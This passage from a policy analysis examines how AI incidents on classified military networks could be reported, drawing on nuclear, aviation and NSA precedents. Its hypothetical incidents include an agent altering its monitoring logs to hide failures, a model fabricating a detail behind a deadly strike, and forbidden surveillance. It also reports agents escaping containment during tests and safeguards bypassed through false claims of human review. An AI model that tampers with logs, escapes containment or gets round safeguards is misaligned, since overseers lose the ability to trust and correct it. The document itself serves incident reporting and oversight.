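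The agency had tightened its rules for handling the communications long before then, after the 2011 ruling, and the court approved the new rules that November, all in secret. An overseer with real power can therefore correct a fault without publicity, once it finds out. The leak led to a different kind of reform, the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which required the government to review the court's significant opinions for release and provided for outside advisers who could argue before the court.

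### Why outsiders found out

The four events compare as follows. The aviation system is a procedure rather than a single accident, so the table leaves it out.

| Event | Who knew early | What the public learned, and when | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palomares, 1966 | The President and the Spanish government, on the first day | Nuclear weapons aboard after 3 days; a missing bomb and plutonium after 44 days | The accident contributed to the end of constant airborne alert in 1968 |
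| Goldsboro, 1961 | Weapons experts, within weeks | The crash at once; an official assessment of the near miss after 52 years | Faster removal of the cords that pulled out the safety pins |
| Patriot, 2003 | The military and its investigators | The deaths quickly; the board's findings after about 21 months | The board recommended more operator control; the extent of the repairs is unclear |
| NSA audit, 2012 | The agency; its overseers got less detail | The number of incidents after about 15 months, through a leak | The court had already forced one change in 2011; Congress required more openness in 2015 |

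Visible harm did the most to speed up disclosure. The Air Force could not hide hundreds of men with Geiger counters, and two governments could not hide the loss of their aircraft. But it revealed only that something had happened. People who saw the bomber crash in Goldsboro could not have known from that how a switch in one of its bombs was set.

Legal duties mattered less directly. Schlosser eventually obtained the Goldsboro memo under the Freedom of Information Act, but only because he knew enough to ask for it. The surveillance agency was required to report to its court, yet it told the court about one method months late. A duty to report is much more effective when the recipient can check independently, which neither the court nor the public could do.

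Independent recipients of reports were useful when they had authority or expertise of their own. The surveillance court could stop a programme. The Defense Science Board could not give the Army orders, but it knew enough about the technology to question the Patriot's design and was willing to criticise the department in an unclassified document. Sandia understood the bombs best, but could still wait years for officials to act.

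Judging by this record, the public would probably hear about the strike in incident A fairly soon, and perhaps about the model's part in it a year or two later, if investigators noticed it. Incident C might become public through a court case or a leak. Incident B is the most likely to stay secret for decades. It is less visible than the Goldsboro accident, where journalists could at least ask about a crash.

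These comparisons are biased because they include only events that eventually became public. Some secret programmes may have reported their accidents much better than these without outsiders knowing, and others may have concealed them completely.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is who else uses the product. Only the military used the Mark 39 bomb that fell on Goldsboro. Civilians lived under the flight path, but the military could protect them by repairing its own bombs, without telling them how the switch worked. In principle, the military could solve the whole problem by learning from the accident in secret.

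A flaw in a frontier model can also affect the developer's civilian customers. If the Department of Defense blocked log tampering only on its own network, a hospital or bank using a related model would be no safer. Keeping an AI incident secret could therefore leave a known fault in civilian systems, whereas secrecy in the nuclear case was only undemocratic.

The evidence also differs. A crashed bomber leaves wreckage, and Sandia could take the bomb's parts back to a laboratory. An AI incident may leave only logs, which can be deleted on a routine schedule or altered by the agent, as in incident B. Nuclear accidents were also rare enough for experts to study each one. The official list has 32 in thirty years. Language models make mistakes every day, so investigators would have to choose which ones to study.

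Aviation comes closer, because military and civilian aircraft share airports, engines and sometimes whole designs. When an accident involves only military aircraft, the services' joint instruction requires the services to give civilian safety authorities any information the services decide would promote air safety, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's copy. If the accident may involve one of the Transportation Secretary's duties, such as running air traffic control, the military must let the Secretary's department take part in the investigation. The first rule leaves much to military judgement, but it at least requires someone to consider whether civilians need to know.

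## Can an incident be reported without revealing the secret?

A report on incident B has to explain how an agent came to alter its monitoring logs, but it may not have to reveal which unit the agent was working for or what the work was. Secrecy interferes with safety mostly because the mission often helps to explain the failure, and because some failures are themselves worth keeping secret.

### Why disclose a flaw?

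The main reason to disclose a flaw is that the public may be using the same model as the military. There is fairly good evidence that military and public models are closely related. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a rule in the defence AI strategy requiring frontier models to reach the military within 30 days of their release, which leaves a developer little time to build something very different for military users. In June, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said under oath that a government-oriented version of Grok had contributed to Maven's work in the Iran war, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. It is unclear how much that version differs from the public one.

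A particular flaw is less certain to appear in both versions, or in other companies' models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns only that AI failures may transfer between models. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, notes that some vulnerabilities often affect several models or providers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to Ben Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, published by the think tank CNAS. A developer that heard about one of these escapes had good reason to check its own agents, though the escapes don't prove that the models share one flaw. But a failure that depends on one agency's file permissions might never recur elsewhere.

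Disclosure also has to get the problem fixed. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that government testers found people could bypass Anthropic's safeguards by, for example, claiming that a human had already reviewed something, and that Anthropic fixed the problem. This supports telling the developer, which doesn't require telling the public. Arnold and Llerena make a case for wider disclosure, pointing out that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, raised many of the useful questions about the Hugging Face breach.

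### Why keep it secret?

An adversary might exploit a reported flaw if they can trigger it. For example, if a certain phrase makes a model ignore its instructions, an enemy could plant that phrase in documents that American analysts are likely to collect, so publishing the phrase before the flaw is fixed would be reckless. An agent's tendency to edit its logs is harder to exploit from outside, although an intruder already on the network might benefit from unreliable logs.

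Fragments of a report could also plausibly reveal a mission, and the classification rules account for this possibility. But no public study appears to have tested how often an analyst could reconstruct an operation from AI incident reports. The risk surely depends on the fragments, since a date and a unit's name reveal much more than the fact that an agent had permission to write to a folder.

The third concern is that exposure discourages people from reporting. Wiley predicted in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* that contractors might hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if broad reporting rules covered them. Nobody has tested this prediction either. The aviation schemes that protect pilots and controllers from punishment still share the lessons from their reports, so their success supports keeping reporters anonymous much more than keeping the flaw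 secret.

Together, these arguments justify keeping missions secret, and keeping exploitable flaws secret from enemies until someone fixes them. They give much weaker support for hiding a flaw from the developer that trained the model.

### Six reporting designs

Researchers have mostly designed AI reporting systems for civilian models or for other military problems, so their proposals need some adapting.

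A government could send a full account of the incident to a cleared civilian body and publish an unclassified version. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for autonomous cyber weapons. The government would notify a cleared legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising a deployment. The committee would question the technical reviewers in closed session, then publish a redacted finding. For an incident, the 72 hours could run from its discovery. Malik and colleagues argue that witnesses would find it harder to keep a false story consistent under questioning than to write a misleading summary, though they know of no direct test of this. The weakness is that the government controls the public version. In Britain, for example, the Prime Minister reviews what the equivalent committee publishes.

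*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) suggested a similar division for civilian AI, with a voluntary reporting hub that would give government agencies more detail than the public. Companies that let the hub share redacted versions of their reports would keep their access to everyone else's. This is a sensible incentive for companies, but a military command has little use for that access.

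A developer can avoid most redaction by reproducing the flaw on its commercial model and reporting that result. It would give the model an invented task, see whether the failure recurs, and publish the test with its prompts and logs. This is probably lawful if the developer uses no classified information, but it needs its own reason to run the test or an approved description of what to look for. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes coordination centres that could route such a report to any developer or agency that subscribes to a relevant tag, such as a model's name. If the failure doesn't recur, the commercial model may be safe, or the invented task may have left out the feature that caused the problem.

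Delayed release is simpler. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where rapid reporting would interfere with the response, a company could send a brief notice first and a thorough report after resolving the incident. For an incident on a classified network, the public version could wait until the department had replaced the model. But the department is bad at releasing things on time. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that a Pentagon memo blamed "dysfunction" on outdated classification and declassification procedures. The new pilot may speed up reviews, but it would probably help more to set a fixed release date that an official would have to give reasons to postpone. Developers replace frontier models every few months, so a report released two years late may describe a model that is no longer used.

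The department could also publish only aggregate counts, such as how many times a year an agent interfered with its monitoring. Arnold and Llerena recommend letting companies anonymise and aggregate some reports so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. A count reveals almost nothing about any mission, but it doesn't help engineers fix anything and is hard to interpret. A higher count could mean that agents are misbehaving more, that there are more agents, or that administrators have started looking for incidents. Readers would need to know how many agents the military runs, which may itself be secret.

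Cleared outside investigators could examine the evidence without removing it from the secret network. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the most demanding level, an oversight body receives unredacted reports and can inspect the audit, and the auditors may need clearances. For the military, Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified evaluations. Staff at these two centres could plausibly investigate incidents too, but they would still depend on the department for access. Kane and Chaudhry estimate that clearing a new engineer takes most of a year, so the investigators would have to be in place before an incident occurred.

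The most direct design is to notify the developer's cleared safety staff and authorise them to patch every deployment of the model, civilian and military. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) is the nearest published proposal. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" arguing that it posed no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could investigate with extensive access to the model, then order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

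Ortega's definition would cover incident B if the developer had claimed that its model doesn't interfere with monitoring. Developers would therefore have a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case in advance. The proposal covers only publicly deployed models, so it would miss a flaw that exists only in a military version.

Giving the cleared staff authority to patch every deployment would also conflict with the White House's NSPM-11, which bars material changes without government approval. The staff could prepare a repair for the military copy, but an official would have to approve it. They could repair the commercial model without government approval, but only if they could tell their uncleared colleagues what to change.

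### An unclassified version of incident B

Here is how a classified account of incident B might read, with placeholders for the secrets:

> On [DATE], an agent built on [MODEL AND VERSION] was performing [TASK] for [UNIT] on [NETWORK]. Its instructions were [PROMPT]. It could read [FILES] and write to [FOLDER], which also held its monitoring log. After failing [NUMBER] times at [STEP], the agent changed [NUMBER] log entries so that the failures no longer appeared. Its recorded reasoning included [EXTRACT]. An administrator found the changes [INTERVAL] later by comparing the log with a copy on [SYSTEM]. Nobody was harmed. [UNIT] has removed the agent's access to the log.

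An unclassified version might read:

> An AI agent on a government network failed repeatedly at a routine task, then changed its monitoring log so that the failures no longer appeared. It had permission to write to the folder that held the log. An administrator found the changes by comparing the log with a separate copy. Nobody was harmed, and the agent can no longer change its log. Other operators should store logs where agents cannot alter them.

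*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need to find the cause of an incident: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The unclassified version of an incident report contains little of this information.

| Information | What the unclassified version keeps |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Nothing |
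| Task and instructions | Only that the task was routine |
| The agent's recorded reasoning | Nothing |
| Tools and permissions | Permission to write to the log's folder |
| Sequence of actions | Repeated failure, then altered entries |
| How the administrator noticed | Comparison with a separate copy |

Another developer could still act on it by setting its own agent a task with a step that always fails, giving the agent access to the log, and seeing what it does. The developer could also advise customers to keep logs where agents can't access them, which is a good precaution whatever caused the incident.

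The developer could not learn why the agent did it. The agent may have learned in training that visible failures reduce its reward, or it may have mistaken the log for a working file it was supposed to tidy. The two explanations would require different fixes. The agent's recorded reasoning might help decide between them, but it could reveal the secret task. Even complete information may not be enough to identify the cause. Ezell and colleagues point out that when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025, the cause wasn't obvious to OpenAI, which had all its own data.

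Omitting the model's name does the most damage, because the developer that trained the agent could read the unclassified version and assume it was about a competitor's model. The department could fix this by telling that developer privately. If even the supplier's identity were sensitive, the department could send the same notice to all its AI suppliers and ask each to run the test. An enemy would gain little from the published version once the department had checked its other networks for logs that agents could alter.

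### Why the method works badly for incident A

In incident A, the model fabricated a detail that contributed to a deadly strike. The classified account might begin:

> [MODEL] summarised [REPORTS] about [SITE] and stated that [DETAIL], which appeared in none of them. [ANALYST] included the detail in an assessment for [COMMAND], which approved a strike on [DATE].

After removing the secrets, an official could publish something like this:

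> An AI model added an unsupported detail to a summary. A person relied on it when making an important decision, with serious consequences.

Developers would learn nothing from a report that included only the fact that a language model had invented a detail, because everyone in the industry knows that models do this. A useful report would also include what kind of source material the model had, whether it gave a source for the detail, and how long the analyst had to check it. Each of those facts comes close to describing how the military chooses targets. Adding the date could let readers match the report to a strike they had seen on the news.

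A is also harder to reproduce than B. The developer could test its commercial model on invented intelligence reports and would no doubt find some fabrications, but it couldn't know whether they resembled the one in A. For A, a full report to cleared investigators is much more promising than a public account. If the investigators found, for example, that the model often filled gaps between contradictory reports, they could ask the department to approve releasing that one sentence to the developer.

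### Who should receive the reports?

By May 2026, every major US frontier developer had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, test its models before release, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld. Croxton and colleagues preferred CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for their reporting hub partly because it works with companies without regulating them. But CAISI has no permanent legal standing. One director lost the job after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which might make companies doubt that their confidential reports would be safe there. CAISI would also need the Department of Defense's permission to see anything from a classified network.

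The National Security Agency's AI Security Center would have fewer practical difficulties, since the agency regularly works on classified networks. The centre has a role in NSPM-11's partnerships with AI companies, which may include technical support and joint attempts to break models. A June executive order in the Federal Register has the agency's director oversee classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and allows the director to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order also called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse involving the agency, the Treasury and others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

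The centre is a reasonable recipient for a report on B. It is less suitable for A or C, because the NSA is part of the Department of Defense and would be judging its own department. The agency also spies on foreign computers, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it.

Insider-risk offices, which look for trusted people who might leak or sabotage, could also receive reports inside the government. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that agencies should monitor AI models with access to classified networks as they monitor people, and should have procedures for containing a model and reviewing its conduct. Most of the existing rules refer to "a person" or to personnel, so they may not cover an AI agent that alters its logs. Extending the rules to AI models would give incident B an obvious place to be reported, though people outside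 the agency might never learn from it.

An inspector general is the best choice for incident C, the forbidden surveillance, because the investigator should be independent of the user's chain of command. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on government use of AI, proposes that inspectors general investigate AI failures and that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, supplement agencies' own reviews. The GAO has already shown that an outsider can publish criticism of military AI. In October it reported that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The department's responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten positions by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles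 to keep pace with department's ambitions*). An office with so few staff could not handle many incident reports.

Congressional committees have the authority to demand changes, and A is serious enough to need it. But Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive their proposed notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often deny them information about ongoing operations. In the United States, the intelligence committees normally hear about covert actions, but in extraordinary circumstances the President can at first tell only eight senior members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight. These limits may matter less for an incident report, which can wait until an operation is over. But few legislators could diagnose a model, so a committee would still need help from technical experts with security clearances.

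### Warnings between developers

Developers could also warn each other, but their lawyers worry that antitrust law might treat this as collusion. According to Just Security, the law is so unclear that in-house lawyers won't let researchers contact rival companies directly about security problems.

On 23 July 2026, Senator Banks and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to remove this obstacle. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would give companies a defence against antitrust claims when they exchange information in good faith about six kinds of AI security risk: foreign theft or misuse, help with weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of oversight or control, dangerous self-improvement, and vulnerability to unauthorised access. Representative Bob Latta had proposed an earlier form of this exemption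 in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

A company relying on the defence would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes. Companies could also agree to delay a model because of such a risk if they first notified the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office notes that companies already have legal protection for sharing cyber threats but not AI threats. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that under the bill companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". Gandhi is probably right about antitrust, but the bill wouldn't require anyone to share information.

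Incident B fits the bill's category for loss of oversight, which expressly includes deceptive and evasive activity involving AI. A developer that reproduced the log tampering on its commercial model could send competitors the full test, including prompts and logs, with much less fear of an antitrust suit. The bill doesn't mention classified information, so it would not let the developer send them anything from the Secret network. The bill would be of little help with incident A, because an invented detail in an intelligence summary doesn't clearly fit any of the six categories.
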